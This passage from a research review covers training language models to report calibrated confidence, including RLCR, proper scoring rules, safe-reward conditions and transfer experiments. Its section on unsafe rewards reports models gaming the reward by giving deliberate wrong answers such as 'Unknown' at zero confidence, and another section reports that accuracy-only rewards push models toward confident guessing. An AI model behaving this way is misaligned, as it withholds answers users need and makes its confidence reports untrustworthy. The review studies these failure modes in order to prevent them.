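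The improvement may also reflect better difficulty prediction. The patterns in the first experiment had six levels of contrast, and an onlooker could have seen which ones were faint. People may have learned how far to trust their judgements of faint patterns without getting better at noticing when they had misjudged a particular one. The improvement was smaller with only two levels of contrast, which fits this explanation, but the difference was not significant. Comparing people's confidence in right and wrong answers at the same contrast would help test this explanation.

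*Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 46 articles with 5,618 participants. It found an average improvement of 0.59 standard deviations, which is moderate to large. But 60 of the 83 results came from questionnaires and interviews, in which people mostly describe their own thinking. Like the classroom surveys, these 60 results are weak evidence that people's confidence has become more accurate.

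| Type of measure | Number of results | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and interviews | 60 | 0.63 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Efficiency, such as M-ratio | 8 | 0.62 | 0.17 to 1.07 |
| Bias | 7 | 0.49 | 0.08 to 0.90 |
| Sensitivity, such as AUC | 8 | 0.33 | −0.06 to 0.71 |

The finding for efficiency looks encouraging, but it rests on eight results from five studies. The effect on sensitivity was not statistically significant. Zhai and colleagues cite the original training experiment as a success and don't mention the reanalysis or the failed replication, although they updated their search in December 2023.

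Their checks also suggested that studies with disappointing results were missing from the published literature. They report a corrected average of 0.57, but the method they name, robust variance estimation, accounts for related results from the same study and can't make up for missing studies, so the true average may be lower.

The programmes also ranged from classroom teaching to mindfulness, and few of them rewarded accurate confidence. Studies of meditation had inconsistent results. In one experiment that Rouy and colleagues cite, two weeks of meditation training improved confidence judgements about memory. Zhai and colleagues describe a nine-month programme that had no effect on confidence judgements in visual tasks, and another in which people who practised observing their own bodies became less efficient at monitoring their answers.

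### Confidence as inference

One reason reward might improve calibration more easily than discrimination is how people form confidence. The psychologist Asher Koriat has argued since the 1990s that people can't check directly whether a memory is correct, so they infer it from cues such as how familiar the question seems, how quickly an answer comes to mind and how much related information comes with it.

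These cues usually work, because right answers tend to come to mind more easily than wrong ones. They fail when a wrong answer comes easily, because nothing about how it feels then signals an error. Many people asked for the capital of Australia think of Sydney at once and feel sure of it, although the answer is Canberra. Koriat and Morris Goldsmith called such questions "deceptive" in a 1996 paper, and Arnold and colleagues note that people typically give wrong answers to them with high confidence.

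People make similar errors on visual tasks. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* describes a growing number of experiments in which one condition makes people more confident than another but no more accurate. For instance, people tend to give too much weight to evidence for the answer they chose and too little to evidence against it. If researchers strengthen both kinds of evidence in a way that leaves accuracy unchanged, confidence rises.

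If Koriat is right, human self-knowledge is partly inference, but some of the evidence is private, such as how quickly an answer came to mind. People can therefore have privileged access to clues about whether an answer is right without knowing directly whether it is.

Koriat and Goldsmith also distinguished judging an answer from deciding whether to give it. A reward can change that decision, or the number someone attaches to a feeling of confidence, without changing the feeling. To get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, people have to find new cues or rely less on misleading ones, such as how easily "Sydney" comes to mind. They can learn from a score after each answer that a cue misled them this time, but not which cue would have been better.

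Reward and feedback most reliably change how people use the confidence scale, including how sure they need to be before they risk an answer. The evidence that reward and feedback also improve discrimination when accuracy stays the same is much weaker, and depends mainly on one disputed training experiment and several small ones with a new measure. Using the scale better doesn't make people better at picking out which of their own answers are wrong, but as Rouy and colleagues point out, it can help when people share their confidence to reach a joint decision.

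## Rewarding language models for calibrated confidence

Developers often teach language models to reason by rewarding only right answers. The model writes out its working and gives an answer, which earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check each answer. They use it as the baseline when testing rewards for calibrated confidence.

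### Why rewarding only right answers favours guessing

Under this reward, an answer with a probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore better than admitting ignorance, however small p is. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the question. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A model that claims to be 100% sure of every answer earns as much as one that gives the same answers with well-judged confidence, so the training doesn't correct overconfidence.

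Tests that count only right answers have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues report results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is more accurate than the newer model, but if each wrong answer lost one mark, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model would score −4.

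Confident errors come partly from rewards and partly from the training before reinforcement learning, when a model learns from text in which many facts appear only once. Kalai and colleagues show, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know, but a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives no credit for doing so.

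### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which each test question includes its marking scheme so that a model can take the rules into account, as a student would. For example, a question might end with a note that a right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should answer only if it is at least 50% sure. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), the same formula examiners can use for students. The test can also give t marks for a blank and none for an error, which leads to the same choices.

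They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. These are the average marks per question when a wrong answer lost one mark. In the last column, the model answered twice and left the question blank if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
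| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when they knew the penalty, and even better with the check. On an ordinary accuracy test, the check lowered every model's score (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who wanted a high ranking would leave the check out.

The models still took too many risks. Without the check, all four averaged less than zero when a wrong answer lost three or nine marks, so they would have scored higher by leaving every question blank. Kalai and colleagues also accept that real users rarely say how bad an error would be for them. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

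In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using the method Kalai and colleagues had proposed for testing models. For each practice problem, they chose a threshold t at random, told the model the penalty for a wrong answer and rewarded it accordingly. Over 60 training steps, the model gave fewer wrong answers, but the threshold had little effect on its behavior. It refused too many questions even when errors carried no penalty, and still got some wrong at the strictest setting.

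Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to the training. The large penalties probably made this worse. The model loses 99 marks for an error at a threshold of 99%, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite, so a few unlucky answers could outweigh everything else the model had learned.

### RLCR step by step

Damani and colleagues avoid thresholds by asking the model for a confidence figure. They call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model receives a question and writes four things in order: its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The instructions for factual questions tell it to list specific doubts and not to suggest corrections. A program then checks the answer and calculates the reward:

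reward = 1 if right or 0 if wrong, minus (c − 1)² if right or c² if wrong

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and at 30% it earns 0.51. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30%. The model also earns a reward for formatting its response as required, weighted equally with the calibration reward.

The model makes 32 attempts at each question. The training procedure compares the reward for each attempt with the average for that question, then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. It doesn't use a target confidence for each question. If the model gets about half of a certain kind of question right, confidence figures near 50% receive the highest reward on average, so training gradually makes those figures more common.

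Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximises its expected reward under this scheme by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals p, where the penalty is p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

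The reward can rise for different reasons. Suppose half of the model's 32 attempts at a question are right. Its average reward is about 0.05 if it states 95% confidence every time, 0.25 if it states 50% every time, and 0.50 if it states 100% for the right attempts and 0% for the wrong ones. The model needs only an idea of how hard the question is to go from 0.05 to 0.25, but it has to tell its own right attempts from its wrong ones to reach 0.50.

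### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both paragraphs needed to answer the question in a third of cases, one in another third and neither in the rest. The researchers did this to expose the model to different degrees of uncertainty, but an outsider reading the paragraphs could also have noticed when one was missing.

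The researchers tested the model on 1,000 new questions that had both paragraphs, so it could not use missing paragraphs to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also tested it on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, everyday reasoning and graduate-level science.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUC | Unfamiliar ECE |
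|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

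RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, it had less than half the calibration error of ordinary training and much better discrimination. But its average error there was still 21 percentage points, which is too large to take its confidence scores at face value.

The comparison with the ordinarily trained model is slightly unfair, because that model never had to state its confidence during training. The researchers got a figure afterwards by adding the start of a sentence about its confidence to the end of its response and letting it fill in the number. Its poor results show how an untrained confidence figure performs, so they are a low standard for RLCR to beat.

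On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.24, so most of the improvement could have come without any ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The rise in AUC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that RLCR's confidence figures carried information about individual answers.

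To find out whether the reward or the written analysis mattered more, Damani and colleagues tested each model with and without the analysis.

| Training | Written analysis | HotpotQA Brier score | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary | No | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

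The reward made a larger difference than the written analysis of doubts. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write about its doubts helped only a little. But without the analysis, RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was hardly better than that of a model that always wrote 62%. Writing out specific doubts may therefore have contributed a good deal to RLCR's discrimination, although this comparison doesn't include AUC.

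RLCR's confidence scores were also fairly consistent. When the model analysed the same answer several times, its confidence usually changed little. When it gave different answers to the same question across attempts, its average confidence scores for those answers should have totalled at most 100%, because only one could be right. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, so the model could still assign high confidence to contradictory answers.

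A common way to choose among a model's several answers to the same question is by majority vote. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence gave better accuracy than counting all votes equally.

### How much was there already

On HotpotQA, the ordinarily trained model's answer probability had a slightly higher AUC (0.72) than RLCR's stated confidence (0.69). The answer probability is the average of the probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of its answer. This model's training included no reward for confidence. A gap of 0.03 on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, but RLCR clearly did not do better.

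So on this task, the answer probabilities may already have contained the information that RLCR's figures carried. They were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, before writing it down. But their order was informative, so lowering them by a suitable formula would have produced well-calibrated figures with the same AUC. This fits relabelling but doesn't prove it, because RLCR might have reached a similar AUC with a different signal.

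The researchers trained the separate classifier, a second copy of the untrained Qwen model, to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answer was right. Its only input was the text of the question and the solution, and it reached an AUC of 0.66. A model that could use private information about its own answers should have clearly outperformed this classifier, but RLCR's advantage was small.

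In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the models on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers and tested them on three sets of maths problems.

| Method | Maths accuracy | Maths AUC | Maths ECE | Unfamiliar AUC | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary training, answer probability | 72.9% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
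| Ordinary training, probe | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after worked examples of doubt | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

In the maths experiment, the answer probabilities were almost useless. But a simple probe of the ordinarily trained model's activations did nearly as well as RLCR, and the classifier did much better. So the ordinarily trained model's answer probabilities on HotpotQA, and its activations on maths, could be used to separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as RLCR's stated confidence did.

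RLCR matched the classifier on maths only when the model was first trained on DeepSeek-R1's comments on 500 solutions. Without this training, its analyses of maths problems tended to be generic. The comments seem to have taught the model to check its working more specifically, which is more likely to be a real improvement in discrimination than a new way of using the confidence scale would be. But the training also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

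On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR did better than every signal the researchers took from the ordinarily trained models. The reward may have led the model to use cues that apply to many kinds of question, while the classifiers learned cues specific to their training task. These results are harder to explain as a relabelling of the signals the researchers tested, but the model could still just be predicting difficulty better, for example by giving lower confidence on obscure questions.

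### Rules that reward deliberate errors

A model chooses its answers as well as its confidence, which creates a problem that the usual proofs about proper scoring rules don't cover. The easiest way for a model to be perfectly calibrated is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding only calibration can lead models to do this. Adding a reward for correct answers doesn't always prevent it.

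If a scoring rule adds 1 point for a right answer to the logarithmic score, an answer given with confidence c scores 1 + ln c when right and ln(1 − c) when wrong. On a question where the model has a 50% chance of being right, honestly reporting 50% scores 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. A nonsense answer at almost zero confidence scores about 0, so the model does better by giving up on the question.

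The table below compares three rules for a model that tries its best and reports its confidence honestly. A deliberate error at zero confidence scores 0 under all three rules.

| Chance of being right | 1 plus logarithmic score | 1 minus twice the Brier penalty | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.31 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| 50% | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

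In the second and third rules, a wrong answer does not receive the 1 but still incurs the penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the attempt's chance of success is below about 65%. When the Brier penalty counts double, the threshold is 50%. Under RLCR, an honest attempt always has the higher expected reward unless it has no chance of success.

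The logarithmic rule causes trouble at low confidence. A right answer at 10% confidence earns −1.30, while a wrong one earns −0.11, so someone who has already written 10% should hope to be wrong. Under RLCR, the right answer earns 0.19 and the wrong one −0.01. Damani and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind always favours better answers if, at every stated confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. No fixed bonus for right answers can make the logarithmic rule safe, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

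The London marks meet the same condition. A right answer earns more than a wrong one at every level, and a wrong answer at level 1 earns no more than a blank, so students can't gain by writing nonsense.

### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give general conditions for a reward that a model can't exploit in this way. They let the reward be any smooth pair of formulas, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Three conditions are together necessary and sufficient:

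1. When c rises slightly, the penalty for a wrong answer must grow by c/(1 − c) times as much as the reward for a right one. This makes honest confidence the best report.
2. Raising c must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise the reward for a wrong one.
3. As c approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions mean that the gap in reward between right and wrong answers never shrinks as confidence rises. So if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it does at every higher confidence too. RLCR only just meets the third condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Giving the Brier penalty any more weight would break it.

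A reward for correctness alone, which has no confidence term for a model to exploit, also meets the conditions. To distinguish it from more useful rewards, Tan and colleagues call a reward strictly safe if raising c always increases both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

The researchers tested their theory by training three small models with different rewards. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of maths problems. For the modified HotpotQA, the researchers removed two paragraphs at random from each question.

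| Reward | Safe in theory | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 53% | 32% | 63% | 21% |
| 1 plus logarithmic score | No | 0% | 27% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 minus twice the Brier penalty | No | 0% | 32% | 53% | 10% |
| RLCR | Yes | 51% | 31% | 63% | 20% |
| c if right, c + ln(1 − c) if wrong | Yes | 33% | 32% | 61% | 19% |

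With the two unsafe rewards, the model's accuracy on DeepMath fell to zero. On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

A user might prefer "Unknown" to a wrong guess, but the marking counted "Unknown" as wrong, and the model gave that response to many questions it could have answered correctly. Its choice of which questions to skip also shows that it could predict difficulty to some extent. A drop in accuracy can therefore be a sign that a model has some ability to predict difficulty but uses it in an unwanted way.

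An unsafe reward doesn't always lead to this behaviour. When the Brier penalty counted double, a model with about a 32% chance of success on hard BigMath problems would have earned more reward by giving up, yet its accuracy barely changed. Reinforcement learning can only make a strategy more common if the model sometimes tries it, and this model may rarely have tried giving up. Tan and colleagues leave open when such gaming will occur.

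A safe reward also doesn't guarantee good results. The last rule in the table satisfies all the conditions, but training with it gave accuracy 20 percentage points below that of ordinary training on easy DeepMath problems. It is almost the same rule that Karlsson and Lunander used on their statistics students, with a penalty that becomes unlimited for a wrong answer at full confidence. The theory describes which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

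The logarithmic rule can be fixed. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about a fifth and proposed limiting confidence to between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%. With the lower weight, the model got 53% of easy DeepMath problems right and 21% of hard questions in the modified HotpotQA, the same as with ordinary training.

They also compared strictly safe rewards that punish overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. In theory, all of these should produce the same figures, since each is highest when the model states its real chance of being right. In practice, the models tended to be more overconfident when the reward punished overconfidence less, so their figures depended partly on the shape of the formula. One would expect this if training stops once the remaining errors barely reduce the reward.

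### Other versions of the reward

After random thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues used all the thresholds at once. The model states a confidence c, and the researchers then calculate what it would have scored at every threshold t if it had answered only when c was at least t. They score a right answer as 1, an error as −1 and a blank as 2t − 1, then average over all thresholds. A right answer averages 2c − c² and a wrong one −c². This is the same as the RLCR reward, because 1 − (1 − c)² is also 2c − c². RLCR can therefore be seen as training a model for users with every possible tolerance for error, all equally common.

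Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with this reward on about 17,000 maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error (smoothed ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary training | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Reward for confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training, critic's prediction | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 |

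The rise in AUC from 0.79 to 0.90 is among the best evidence that rewarding confidence can improve discrimination, because accuracy was only slightly higher. On two sets of easier competition problems, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.96 and from 0.89 to 0.95.

The critic in the last row is a second network that this type of reinforcement learning uses to predict how much reward a response will earn. It did almost as well as the model's own stated confidence and was much better calibrated. Wu and colleagues noticed that its prediction fell when the model reached a contradiction in its written working, started guessing or used much of the available space with little progress, but not at the earlier step where the mistake had occurred. Anyone who reads the working can see these signs, so a model could become much better at judging its maths answers without any privileged access.

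Wu and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was in each step of its solution, though they could check only the final answer during training. They treated the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution. Measured against GPT-5's marking of each step, the AUC for steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once. Given a patient's symptoms, the model might suggest tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. It earns 1 for each right answer and loses the average Brier penalty. On a set of medical cases, 77% of the diagnoses it listed were acceptable, compared with 65% when a model trained with single-answer RLCR answered three times. But its first choice was right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%.

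In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if the two confidence levels differ. When the answer is wrong, the model loses extra reward for having been confident in its reasoning. Lee and Lee also retrained models with RLCR on maths problems, which provides an independent check of RLCR. These are the averages on six sets of questions from other subjects.

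| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 43.5% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

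On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR greatly improved both models' calibration but barely improved their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is the pattern expected from relabelling. The AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.66 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. RLCR looks much better than ordinary training on Qwen3-8B mainly because ordinary training reduced the AUC to 0.55. On maths, which the models had practised, RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's AUC from 0.51 to 0.76, though its accuracy also rose by ten points.

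RL-ARC had the lowest calibration error in each group, but its formula rewards understating confidence. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest average reward by stating 40% for its answer and 20% for its reasoning. Smaller weights produce a smaller bias. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so lowering their stated confidence could reduce their calibration error there even if they got no better at judging which of their answers are right. The reward also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, because the program checks only the final answer.

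All these training experiments used small open-weight models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Rewarding calibrated confidence might help a larger model more if it starts with better signals about its own errors. It might also help less if the model's stated confidence is already better calibrated.

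## Whether trained confidence carries over to new subjects and new ways of asking

A student who has practised certainty-based marking in physiology may have learned to notice when an answer feels uncertain. That skill should also help in a pharmacology exam, or if the teacher drops the three levels and asks the student to star the five answers most in need of checking. Learning only to avoid level 3 on kidney questions will help with neither. Researchers apply the same reasoning to language models by training a model to state its confidence in one format, then changing the subject or the format to see whether the improvement persists.

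Confidence that stays accurate on new subjects could come from a sense of which questions are hard, rather than from self-knowledge. A model that does badly when asked in a new format may still have a real signal about its own answers and need practice expressing it, just as someone who can tell which of two suitcases is heavier may be bad at guessing their weights in kilograms.

Earlier evidence of transfer is mixed. People who trained on a visual task scored better on a memory task they had not practised, perhaps only because they gave higher confidence ratings. RLCR improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects in two sets of experiments, but it clearly improved discrimination on those subjects in only one.

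Without special training, models report inconsistent confidence when the request is worded differently. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats and found a correlation of only 0.126 between the figures from two of them, below the 0.60 they had set as the minimum for treating stated confidence as a stable property of the model. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that stated confidence depended on the wording of the request, though less so in larger models.

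### Teaching models to report their own consistency

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most thorough transfer tests, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They trained the models on expert multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), school maths problems (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA).

Each model first answered every question ten times. The researchers recorded its most common answer and how many of the ten matched it, then calculated how often answers with that much agreement were right. On MMLU-Pro, for example, an answer given eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning then trained the model to give that answer, right or wrong, with a confidence of about 35%. The researchers shifted each confidence figure at random by up to five points, which led the models to use a wider range of figures but made little difference to calibration or discrimination.

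On new questions from the trained subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Its ECE fell by 0.57 and its AUC rose by 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.20).

| Question set | AUC before | AUC after | AUC of agreement among ten answers | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
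| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The fall in ECE is larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, leaving a harder set. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini got 21% of the maths test questions right, so an ECE of 0.75 means its stated confidence averaged about 96%. On the full set of maths problems, its most common answer was right 46% of the time, and the same confidence would have given an ECE of about 0.50.

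Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version to report raw agreement, so that eight matching answers out of ten meant 80% instead of 35%. Its AUC was about the same, but its ECE was 0.27 higher. Converting agreement into realistic percentages therefore improved calibration but had little effect on discrimination. The gain in discrimination came from learning to report agreement. Before training, the model's answers already varied more on some questions than on others, but its stated confidence clustered around 85%, 90% and 95% on all of them. After training, the confidence stated in one response was about as informative as the agreement among ten.

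But each question had only one label. The training data never included a right and a wrong answer to the same question with different confidence figures, so the model could have met its training targets by learning which questions it tends to answer inconsistently. It would then be predicting how difficult each question is for this particular model.

### Medicine, law and common misconceptions

The researchers then tested the models on medical questions (MetaMedQA), legal questions (LegalBench) and questions that invite a popular false belief (TruthfulQA). All the trained models in this table were trained on the three original subjects. "Ratings" means training to state a percentage for one answer, and "comparisons" means training to choose which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly.

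| Test | Training | GPT-4.1-mini AUC | GPT-4.1-mini ECE | Llama AUC | Llama ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | None | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | Ratings | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | Comparisons | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | None | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| MetaMedQA | Ratings | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
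| MetaMedQA | Comparisons | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| MetaMedQA | Both | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| LegalBench | None | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| LegalBench | Ratings | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| LegalBench | Comparisons | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| LegalBench | Both | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

Training on ratings raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUC on new subjects by an average of 0.05, less than a third of the gain on trained subjects. ECE fell by only 0.03 on average, and on TruthfulQA it rose for both models. This may be because the models trained on difficult questions, got most of them wrong, and learned to give confidence figures too low for TruthfulQA, where they were right about 80% of the time.

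Training on a single subject carried over less well. After training on maths alone, GPT-4.1-mini got worse at judging its trivia answers, with AUC falling from 0.75 to 0.71. Training on trivia alone barely helped with MMLU-Pro and cut accuracy on maths from 21% to 6%. *CalibraRL* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to answer or abstain, also found that transfer depended on the training and test question sets. If the models had learned a general sense of certainty, transfer should depend less on the training subject.

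### Choosing between two questions

In the comparison task, the model chooses between two questions before answering both. The researchers trained it to choose the question with more agreement among its ten earlier answers. They measured how often it did so and, when it answered exactly one question correctly, how often it had chosen that one.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on comparisons improved its comparisons on new subjects, raising its score by 0.07 when judged by agreement and by 0.05 when judged by correctness. But training on one task did little to improve the other. After training on ratings alone, the model's comparisons on new subjects were 0.02 worse by agreement and no better by correctness. After training on comparisons alone, the AUC of its ratings changed by −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.01).

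Those tests changed the subject and the task together, which made transfer harder. The supplementary results also cover the trained subjects, where only the task changed. Training on comparisons raised the AUC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-Pro, and by 0.02 and 0.03 on the other two sets. The same training improved Llama's ratings on one set and worsened them on two. Training on ratings still did little for either model's comparisons.

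Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned rating and comparing as separate routines. Timing may also matter. The model rates an answer after writing it but compares two questions before answering either, so a signal that depends on the written answer could help only with rating. The lack of transfer between the tasks also counts against the model having learned a general sense of question difficulty, which should have helped with both.

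Compared with training on ratings alone, training on both tasks together raised the average AUC of ratings on new subjects by 0.03 for each model and lowered ECE by 0.04 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.03 for Llama. Compared with training on comparisons alone, it improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons but made Llama's slightly worse. The researchers suggest that joint training encourages a partly shared signal. More practice could also explain the gains, since these models trained on examples of both tasks. To test for a shared signal, researchers would need a format the models had not practised, such as declining to answer.

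### ConfTuner

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score in supervised training. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to every figure from 0% to 100%. ConfTuner calculates the Brier penalty for each figure, multiplies it by the probability of writing that figure, and adds up the results. If a model is equally likely to write 10% or 90% beside a wrong answer, its penalty is half of 0.01 plus half of 0.81, or 0.41.

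Training adjusts the weights to reduce this average penalty, which Li and colleagues prove is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its real chance of being right. In reinforcement learning, the model has to output a better figure before training can reward it, whereas ConfTuner scores every figure at once. ConfTuner needed only 2,000 questions, one answer to each, and four minutes of training.

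The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other datasets, covering maths, trivia, everyday reasoning and common misconceptions. These are the averages for the four datasets.

| Model | AUC, numbers | ECE, numbers | AUC, "high", "medium" or "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
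| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Ministral 8B, before | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Ministral 8B, after | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

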